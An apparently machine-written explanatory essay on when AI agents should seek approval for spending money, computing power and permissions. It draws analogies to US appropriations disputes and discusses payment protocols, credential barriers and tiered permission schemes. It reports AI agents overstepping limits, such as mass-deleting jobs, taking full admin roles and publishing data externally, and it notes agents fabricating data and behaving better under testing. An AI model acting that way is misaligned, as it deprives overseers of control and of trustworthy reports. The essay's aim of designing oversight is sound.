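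Opponents of the barriers also sued. No law required the missing approval, so they relied on the conditions in the transfer law, which allowed transfers only for unforeseen military needs and never for an item that Congress had refused to fund. A federal judge blocked the use of the money in 2019, but the Supreme Court let construction go ahead that July, finding that the groups likely had no right to sue under that law. In June 2020 an appeals court ruled the 2019 transfers illegal. President Biden halted construction in January 2021, and that summer the Supreme Court set aside the lower courts' rulings because circumstances had changed. The courts never gave a final ruling on whether the transfers were legal, and contractors had already built much of the barrier.

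### Paying the troops during a shutdown

On October 1, 2025, the U.S. government's annual appropriations lapsed, including those that pay the armed forces. Service members were due to be paid on October 15. During the 2013 shutdown, Congress had passed a law to pay them. A similar bill was now pending in the House, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the House had not met since September 19.

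The Pentagon began the year with $382.4 billion left from earlier appropriations, which the Congressional Research Service describes as available for the purposes set in those laws. It chose $8 billion meant for research and development to cover military pay. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-8* (2025), issued on October 15, directed the Pentagon to use any remaining funds with a "reasonable, logical relationship" to military pay.

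The phrase comes from the test for whether an expense fits an appropriation. A Congressional Research Service analysis of the shutdown describes the administration's reasoning, as given in White House talking points published by a news organization. If Congress provides a specific account for an expense, an agency normally cannot pay for it from a more general one. The administration argued that this restriction no longer applied because the personnel accounts had lapsed and no longer existed in law. It also argued that military pay is related to research because troops who cannot meet their household needs cannot effectively use new technology.

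The Congressional Research Service calls the first argument apparently novel. Agencies have considerable discretion on the second, but the Government Accountability Office has held that a connection can be too remote.

*How Trump Violated the Law to Pay the Military* (Kogan, 2025) makes the fullest case against the payments. Kogan, a budget expert at the left-leaning Center for American Progress and a former adviser at Biden's OMB, compares an appropriation to a credit card that expires on a fixed date and works only in certain shops. He argues that the personnel appropriation had expired and that the administration spent research money on a purpose it did not cover. A formal transfer would not have helped, he adds, because the money would have taken on the personnel account's expiration date. In Axios' *Trump's shutdown funding workarounds are on shaky legal ground* (2025), Jessica Riedl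 of the conservative Manhattan Institute agreed that the transfer authorities did not cover the move.

The White House also cited earlier presidents who had spent first and sought approval later. Kogan replies that most of those cases came before the Antideficiency Act, and that in three of the four later ones Congress afterward passed a law legalizing the spending, which would have been unnecessary if it had already been legal.

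Kogan's argument seems stronger. Under the administration's reading, Congress would lose control over a purpose by declining to fund it, because once the specific account lapsed, all the general accounts would become available for it. That is hard to reconcile with the Constitution's ban on spending without an appropriation.

Even so, the law had little force. Willfully violating the Antideficiency Act is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, but according to Kogan nobody has ever been prosecuted for it. The prosecutors work for the President, who can also issue pardons. Only someone harmed by the payments could sue, and the troops had gained from them. A contractor might qualify if it had been certain to receive the research money, but probably not if it had only hoped to. In December the legal group Democracy Forward asked GAO to look into spending during the shutdown (*Potential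 violations of the Antideficiency Act*, 2025).

There was no obvious financial sanction either. The spending law of February 2026 gave the department $8.4 billion more than it had requested. Congress had many other reasons for that figure, but the law gave the department little reason to fear for its budget.

A principal who would agree to a request may still want something in return. An AI agent might skip the request because it is confident of the answer, and the best defense of the military payments is similarly that Congress would have agreed to them, since support for military pay was overwhelming. But unpaid troops would have put pressure on Congress and the President to end the shutdown, and Bloomberg Government's *Trump Orders Pentagon to Pay Troops Despite Shutdown* (2025) reported that the order threatened to prolong it. The speech project's manager might likewise agree to lend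 40 processors this week on condition that the translation team returns the hours next week, but would have much less to bargain with once the loan had started.

### When fear of a sanction is enough

The agency in these cases can ask first or act first. Let *G* be what the agent gains from a move and *a* the chance that the principal would approve it. Let *p* be the chance that the principal imposes a sanction for an unapproved move and *L* what the agent would then lose. Asking is worth *aG* on average, and acting without asking is worth *G* − *pL*. The agent does better to ask if

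*pL* > (1 − *a*)*G*.

The table applies this to a loan that is worth 100 points to the speech agent:

| Situation | Chance of approval | (1 − *a*)*G* | Expected sanction, *pL* | Better for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine loan | 90% | 10 | 50 | Ask |
| Loan the manager would probably refuse | 10% | 90 | 50 | Act |
| Routine loan on the project's last day | 90% | 10 | 0 | Act |

Fear of a sanction is therefore weakest for the requests the manager would refuse, which the manager most needs to see. NASA's requests were closer to the first row. The committees usually did not object to its programs, and the flexibility it could lose was worth more than any one overrun. The border barriers were in the second row, because the House was certain to refuse and the President cared more about the barriers than about the Pentagon's relations with its committees. The pocket rescissions of 2025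 and 2026 also fit in the second row.

The model also helps explain why routine approvals continued. In fiscal 2019, the year of the first border transfers, the department still sent the committees its ordinary requests and accepted their refusals. The sanction was large enough to make the department comply on ordinary requests but far too small to prevent the border transfers.

A principal can try to raise *p* or *L*, but a severe sanction often hurts the principal too. Congress wants the Pentagon to be able to respond to emergencies, so a threat to remove the Pentagon's transfer authority is not very credible. The NASA threat was credible because the committees could make one space agency return for a new law with little harm to themselves. A manager who shuts down the speech agent for making an unapproved loan also loses the agent's remaining work on the speech project.

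With AI agents, it is unclear what *L* would be. An agent that stops after two weeks has no later budget to protect. Its developer can train a future version differently, but the running agent may not care about that. Making it care would be risky, because an agent that worries about its future has a reason to hide its mistakes. Sanctions make more sense for the people and companies behind the agent. A vendor that loses customers when its agents ignore approval rules has a reason to build agents that can't ignore them.

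### Rules written for the model

Developers also write rules for how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec, require a model doing highly autonomous work to stay within a scope agreed with the user. The scope covers the subgoals the model may pursue, the acceptable side effects (including spending), and the tools and other agents it may use. Under this rule, the speech agent should lend processors only if the agreed scope includes lending.

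Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for Claude, relies more on judgment. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on a long task, and encourages Claude to keep working in the meantime or make choices that are easy to reverse. But it calls for special caution before potentially destructive actions, when pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay. The speech agent would have to decide whether a loan counts as destructive when the hours it uses can't be returned.

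Unlike barriers, such rules can cover cases that nobody foresaw. They can also work very well when the terms are clear, as Yang and colleagues found when they stated the scope of each request. However, the model that has to follow the rule also decides whether it applies. Models also don't always stop at a restriction they recognize. In most of the cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, Claude had worked around one.

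A written rule and a barrier together prevent more unauthorized actions than either does alone. Suppose an agent would overstep in 100 of 10,000 actions, a good written rule cuts that to ten, and a barrier blocks 95 percent of the remaining attempts. An average of 0.5 unauthorized actions would get through with both, compared with five with the barrier alone and ten with the rule alone. The benefit of combining them is smaller if the attempts that remain despite the rule are the hardest for the barrier to detect.

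*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, drawing on the practices of leading developers. The first is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires, and the last is human oversight. The paper adds that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so the lack of incentives to use them is itself a problem.

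A principal will want to relax approval as an agent proves reliable, and can estimate how far. As before, the threshold for requiring approval is roughly the cost of a review, *c*, divided by the share of requests that the reviewer rightly refuses. If the reviewer has checked *n* requests and found none to refuse, the "rule of three" gives about 95 percent confidence that this share is below 3/*n*, so the threshold can rise to about *cn*/3. If a review costs $10, a clean record of 300 requests supports a threshold of $1,000, and 3,000 requests support $10,000.

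This assumes that past requests resemble future ones. Three hundred sensible purchases of recordings are weak evidence of how an agent will handle loans of processors, and a new version of the model should have to build its own record. The record may also make an agent look more reliable than it is if the agent behaves better when it detects a test. Bengio and colleagues call such behavior a major challenge to safety testing. Ordinary work is therefore better evidence than a special trial. The manager should also be ready to lower the threshold again.

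### Barriers outside the model

A barrier works even if the agent has misread the rule or decided to ignore it. The simplest is a credential, a digital key that a system checks before it does what an agent asks. The speech agent's credential lets it start jobs under any project's name. The company could replace it with one valid only for the speech project that expires after 14 days. The cluster would then reject a translation job from the agent. This works only if the agent cannot issue itself new credentials or read other people's, which programmers sometimes leave in shared files.

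A quota limits the amount an agent can use, but not the purpose. The cluster can reject a request for a 65th processor, and a payment card can decline any purchase that would take the total above $20,000. Quotas are easy to check, but they allow bad uses as readily as good ones, so the agent could still spend the whole $20,000 on useless recordings.

For moves that need a person's judgment, software can tie each approval to one exact action:

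1. The agent submits the loan as a structured record with the borrower, the number of processors, the start and end times, and the program to run.
2. The approval software shows the manager that record and computes a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if any detail changes.
3. If the manager agrees, the software signs the fingerprint with a key that the agent can't use, and adds an expiry time.
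4. When the agent submits the job, the cluster computes the fingerprint again from the job itself and checks it against the signed one.
5. The cluster runs the job if they match and the approval is still valid, then marks the approval as used.

The agent could not use one approval for a different loan, or for the same loan twice. The fingerprint has to cover the program's contents as well as its name, or the agent could get approval for a harmless program and then change it.

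Whether a barrier can enforce a duty to ask depends on who controls it. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has a similar barrier in its power to release federal money, but it belongs to the executive branch, and the order on military pay simply directed the Pentagon to coordinate with OMB's director. A computing cluster that checks approvals gives no more protection than OMB does if the agent has administrator rights and can turn the check off.

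### Are barriers too rigid?

Barriers stop good moves along with bad ones. Nobody can list every useful purchase in advance, and an agent blocked from making one at midnight may waste the rest of the night. NASA made this argument about ceilings set in law, and Justice Byron White made a broader version of it in his *Chadha* dissent. Without the legislative veto, he wrote, Congress had to choose between writing laws for endless special circumstances and handing its power to the executive.

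Congress faces White's dilemma because it must pass a new law to lift a legal barrier, whereas a manager in a company can lift a barrier by pressing a button. The ruling barred Congress from using the arrangement it would have liked best, a firm prohibition that a few people can lift quickly, but it doesn't apply to a computing cluster. The main drawback of a barrier there is the wait until somebody answers.

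Holding every loan for approval sometimes costs more than it saves. Suppose each held loan loses $20 while it waits, a bad loan would cost $3,000, and the manager refuses every bad one. Holding loans then saves money only if more than about one in 150 is bad. If the speech agent's small overnight loans are bad less often than that, the company should let it make them without approval, up to a quota, and keep the barrier for larger loans and for customers' calls.

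An emergency override can solve much of the remaining problem. When a losing bidder for a federal contract protests to GAO, the agency generally has to stop work on the contract until GAO has considered the case, unless compelling circumstances rule out waiting. The Congressional Research Service notes that two appeals courts upheld this pause, partly because the agency could override it. The cluster could similarly let the speech agent borrow up to ten processors for an hour to prevent data loss, and message the manager at once. The list of emergencies should be short, and the software should confirm the emergency from its own records where it can, because an agent that can freely declare emergencies can avoid asking for approval whenever it wants.

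A rigid control can also lead an agent with no way to ask for approval to treat a refusal as a technical fault and try a different tool or another project's credential. The error message should therefore identify the refusal as deliberate, give the agent a way to request approval, and list other work it may do while it waits.

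## Money, compute and permissions compared

The speech agent holds money, computing power and permissions, which differ in four ways that should affect when it must ask for approval. A quota works well for processors but badly for access to customers' calls, because the agent can either read the calls or it can't.

| | Money | Computing power | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone undo a move? | Often, through a refund or cancellation | The processors come back, but the hours don't | Someone can revoke the right, but not what the agent did with it |
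| How fast does harm grow? | At the rate of spending, up to the balance | Hour by hour, or at once if a job loses its work | Sometimes all at once |
| Is use easy to meter? | Yes, in one currency | Hours are easy to count, but their value isn't | No, because rights have no common unit |
| Does the move help the agent make further moves? | Only through what the money buys | Sometimes, because agents run on computing power | Often directly |

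### How AI agents pay

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, now continues its development. An agent pays under AP2 by presenting a mandate, a digitally signed record of what the user has authorized. In the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol*, a user who is present sees the finished order and signs for exactly that. If the user will be away, the process has more steps:

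1. The agent drafts a set of conditions for the purchase.
2. The user reads and signs them on a screen that no language model controls.
3. The agent finds an order that meets the conditions, and the shop signs the order's details.
4. The agent signs a payment for that order and submits it with the user's conditions.
5. The shop and the payment companies compare the order and the payment with the conditions, using ordinary code, and refuse if they don't match.

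Signing for a finished order is prior approval of one purchase, whereas signing conditions approves a rule in advance. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the conditions can fix the permitted sellers, the price range, the dates, the number of purchases and a total budget. In the sample data, an agent may pay one shop up to $200 within an hour, and it spends $199. The manager of the speech project could similarly let the agent buy from two named sellers, for at most $1,000 at a time and $5,000 in all. (The manager's developers should check the units. AP2 defines the price range in cents, but its sample budget reads 1000.00, and confusing the two would make a limit 100 times too high or too low.)

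AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* tells developers to treat every language model as a potential attacker, on the assumption that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The signed conditions are meant to limit the loss when an agent chooses badly, but a compromised agent might use the same conditions for two orders at once. The rules forbid the agent to do this, but they let payment companies choose whether to refuse the second order. Requiring them to refuse it would be safer, since the agent doesn't control those companies.

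Stripe's *Enable agents to spend* describes a wallet in which the customer approves every purchase. The agent submits the price, the seller and an explanation of at least 100 characters. According to Link, the Stripe service that runs the wallet, the customer approves with a passkey, fingerprint or face scan. The agent then receives a card number or token that works once. If the customer doesn't answer within 30 minutes, the request expires. An approval covers only the original amount, so the agent has to ask again if the price rises.

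The agent writes the explanation itself, though, and for card payments it also supplies the seller's name. After a refusal it may submit a new request, whereas the 1974 Act bars a President from proposing the same cancellation twice. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* announced plans to let people set spending limits and choose when agents can act without further approval, which would bring the wallet closer to AP2's signed conditions.

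These controls work because a payment has an amount and a payee that software can check. They can't check whether a purchase is useful. If the speech agent buys $5,000 of worthless recordings from a permitted seller, the payment will pass every check, and the company can at best hope for a refund.

### Hours that nobody can refund

If the speech agent lends out processors, the company can make up the lost hours only by taking them from another project later.

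Long training jobs save their progress at intervals, so stopping one wastes the computing time used since the last save. If a job on 64 processors saves every four hours, stopping it at a random moment wastes 128 processor-hours on average and up to 256. If it never saves, stopping it after three days wastes 4,608 processor-hours.

Anthropic describes a long internal session in which Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which a cluster runs programs. Claude also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. Anthropic doesn't say what Claude was trying to achieve or how recently the jobs had saved their progress, so it's unclear how large a loss the check prevented.

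A quota on processors would not have prevented this, because deleting a job uses almost no computing power. Notification afterward would have come too late. The useful controls would be a limit on how many jobs an agent can stop without asking, and a message showing how much unsaved work each job holds. Anthropic has added something similar for code. Before a command runs that could discard unsaved changes, the check now receives a list of the files that have them.

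Meters also count wasted hours as ordinary work, so a company that looks only at usage can't see the waste. Reid and colleagues describe a mid-2025 case in which one of four agents organizing an event invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent created an empty file with a matching name, and all four then took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, wasting more than eight hours each, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

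Computing power can also increase what an agent can do. An agent that borrows 40 processors, for example, could use them to run more copies of itself. That use should require approval even when an ordinary loan of the same size doesn't.

### Permissions that lead to other permissions

In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude was asked to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. The automated check caught the mismatch. The choice may have been innocent, since a role that permits everything certainly permits reading bills and finding the right narrow role takes more work, but the risk to the account would have been the same whatever the reason.

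The main reason for a stricter rule on permissions is that a bad permission can change how much budget an agent has and who finds out what it does, whereas a bad purchase uses up part of the existing budget. Somebody with full control of a cloud account can typically raise budgets, turn off alerts, create new credentials and delete records. An agent with that role could therefore remove its other limits, including the hard cap that bounds the loss when notice comes late.

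It is also hard to tell from a permission's name how much access it gives. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes controls for agents that manage programs on Kubernetes, widely used software for running clusters. It recommends that agents not be able to run commands inside other programs, read stored passwords, issue access tokens or edit the access rules, because each of these leads directly to wider rights. Permission to read stored passwords sounds like read-only access, but it effectively gives an agent every right those passwords unlock.

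People also misjudge how much a permission allows. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules that let it run some commands without asking. Only 5 percent allowed every command, but another 43 percent allowed a general programming tool such as Python, which can do almost anything. Anthropic's automated check now ignores such broad rules.

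The calculation behind spending thresholds also works for permissions, but the possible loss has to include everything the agent could reach. With a $10 review that catches 60 percent of bad requests, purchases below about $830 weren't worth reviewing. But if an agent with an administrative role could do $2 million of damage, the same review prevents $120 of losses on average, even when only one such request in 10,000 is bad.

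### Why agencies may not enlarge their own budgets

Congress has similar rules against agencies adding to the funds it gives them. GAO's *Principles of Federal Appropriations Law* (2016) explains that the ban on unauthorized transfers covers even a short loan the agency means to repay. An agency also can't avoid the ban by calling a transfer something else. The United States Information Agency once used radio construction money for a $4.6 million exhibition and called this a reprogramming. GAO disagreed in 1992, because that account could not pay for exhibitions and no law let the agency transfer the money. Informal approval from Congress can't make such a transfer legal either.

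An unauthorized transfer also breaks the rules against using money for the wrong purpose and against augmenting the receiving account, which means adding to the amount Congress provided. If the agency then commits more from that account than it lawfully holds, it violates the Antideficiency Act as well.

The rule against augmentation restricts agencies from finding extra money for their programs. Congress controls agencies partly by deciding how large those programs can be, and an agency with its own income would depend on Congress less. So an agency may spend the fees it collects only if a law allows it. The Interior Department can spend recreation fees from national parks without a further appropriation, but the Environmental Protection Agency can't use its fees for checking vehicles and engines until Congress appropriates them. Even with authority to transfer money, the Department of Agriculture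 generally can't increase an account by more than 7 percent.

An agency also cannot give itself authority by regulation or practice. In a 1920 case, a railroad relied on the War Department's practice of paying to transport officers' private horses. That practice did not give the department authority to pay, because Congress had never authorized the expense.

In the speech project, the equivalent of augmentation would be accepting 20 extra processors from a team that doesn't need them. The project would lose nothing, but the manager should still decide whether it deserves the larger total of 84 processors, because the manager approved only 64.

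The Antideficiency Act points to a different gap, which is that a cap on payments doesn't limit what an agent can commit to pay. An agent with $20,000 could sign a contract for $50,000 of recordings, because no money moves until the bill arrives. By then the company may owe the full amount. GAO notes a similar effect in government, where Congress has little practical choice but to provide the money once it has let an agency sign contracts in advance. A company should therefore count commitments against the cap when the agent makes them, and treat the right to sign contracts as a separate permission.

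### Is a narrow permission safer than a large sum?

Not every permission needs a stricter rule than every sum of money. Ten minutes' access to one folder of error logs is much less dangerous than $15,000. An AP2 mandate is a narrow, temporary permission, and AP2 recommends giving it the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish the task. Granting narrow, temporary permissions automatically also spares the manager many requests that would probably get little attention.

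An agent can still do a lot of harm with a short-lived permission. An agent that copies files at 100 megabytes a second can copy 60 gigabytes in ten minutes, which is 1,000 hours of customers' calls if a minute of speech takes up one megabyte. An agent with ten minutes of administrative control could create a second credential that never expires.

It seems safe to grant a permission automatically if it names the exact data or system, can't be extended by the agent, can't be used to gain other permissions, and doesn't let the agent do lasting harm before the permission expires. Access to the error logs would qualify if they contain no passwords or personal data, but even a minute's access to customers' calls would not if the agent could also send files outside the company. In a third incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public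 code-sharing site instead, but the check blocked it. The check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so users who want to do that must run the command themselves or leave that mode.

Federal law makes a comparable exception for temporary moves. An agency may charge a shared purchase to one account and later divide the cost among the accounts that benefit, if all of them have money available and the agency settles up by the end of the fiscal year. The Department of Homeland Security's Preparedness Directorate used this authority but did not appear to divide the costs properly. GAO concluded that, to that extent, the directorate had improperly augmented its appropriations. A temporary permission needs the same follow-up, and software rather than the agent should make sure it ends.

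### Rights passed to other agents

AP2's current specification does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another. The basic rule should be the same as in Tallam's system, where an agent can't pass on more rights than it holds. Otherwise the speech agent could start a helper with administrative control and have it raise the processor quota, without exceeding its own permissions.

The agent might also ask an existing agent with wider rights to act for it. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem, in which one program misuses its authority on behalf of another that lacks it. Reid and colleagues consider language models especially prone to it because developers generally don't train them to question whether the sender of an instruction had the authority to give it. They recommend narrowing authority at each step of a delegation and checking it again before every privileged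 action, since the principal may have withdrawn it.

Podala Narasimha adds that an agent acting for a person should have only the rights they both hold. If a manager may read bills and customers' calls, and the agent may read bills and start jobs, then the agent may do nothing but read bills when it acts for the manager. Otherwise a junior employee could use an agent with broader rights to see files the employee may not open.

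One objection is that a helper sometimes needs a right its parent should not have. A payments program, for example, must hold card details that the speech agent should never see. But the company gives the program that right directly, not through the speech agent, and the program has to check whether the original request was authorized before it uses the card details.

The rule limits the helpers' combined permissions, because any right a helper receives is one the parent already had. Helpers that spend money also need a shared spending limit, because the rule doesn't cap their combined spending.

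Helpers may also keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. If the manager stops the speech agent, a helper could keep buying recordings unsupervised. Reid and colleagues recommend sending the shutdown signal to every helper, and setting time limits and caps on the number of agents in case the signal fails.

### A scheme of tiers

Podala Narasimha's table combines several of the arrangements and sorts actions by type and by where they happen. Staging is a copy of a system where developers rehearse changes before making them in production, the version customers use.

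| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Make a change | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Letting agents propose changes freely is a good choice because a person reviews each proposal before it takes effect in production. The ban on deletions in production is also less strict than it looks, because an agent can still propose one. If a person accepts it, the system keeps a history and a way to reverse the change. Deletion is never automatic, even in development, and this rule would have covered the jobs in Anthropic's incident.

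A weakness of sorting actions by type is that an agent can achieve much the same effect with a different type of action. Reducing a program to zero running copies resembles deleting it, so Narasimha adds a separate rule forbidding the reduction to zero. But cutting the program from 50 copies to one counts as an ordinary change, which in staging would require only notice. Narasimha also doesn't specify whether that notice comes before or after the change.

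The columns are based on the assumption that mistakes outside production do little harm. That is often true of a website under development, but a company may well classify its research cluster as development even though its training jobs represent weeks of computing. Stopping processes on that cluster would then be automatic. For computing power, the amount of unsaved work would be a better guide than the name of the environment.

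Letting an agent read data automatically suits system logs better than customers' calls. Narasimha wants software to remove keys and personal data from logs before an agent sees them. Personal data can't be removed this way for the speech agent, because it needs the customers' voices.

The table has no row for permissions, but the text says agents may not change the access rules in any environment. That is the right default for an agent's own rights. Narasimha also recommends that the platform team control the link between an agent's account on the cluster and its rights in the cloud. Otherwise, an agent that could edit its own settings might expand those rights.

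Narasimha reports no measurements of how well the scheme works. The paper's sample code is only illustrative, and it doesn't match the table. One sample policy stops agents from deleting programs in any environment, so an approval in development would have no effect. Another permits a restart in production after approval but refuses it in development, where the table makes it automatic. Narasimha acknowledges that policies in different tools can become inconsistent and need testing. A manager could test them by having the agent attempt one harmless example of each action in each environment and comparing the results with the table.
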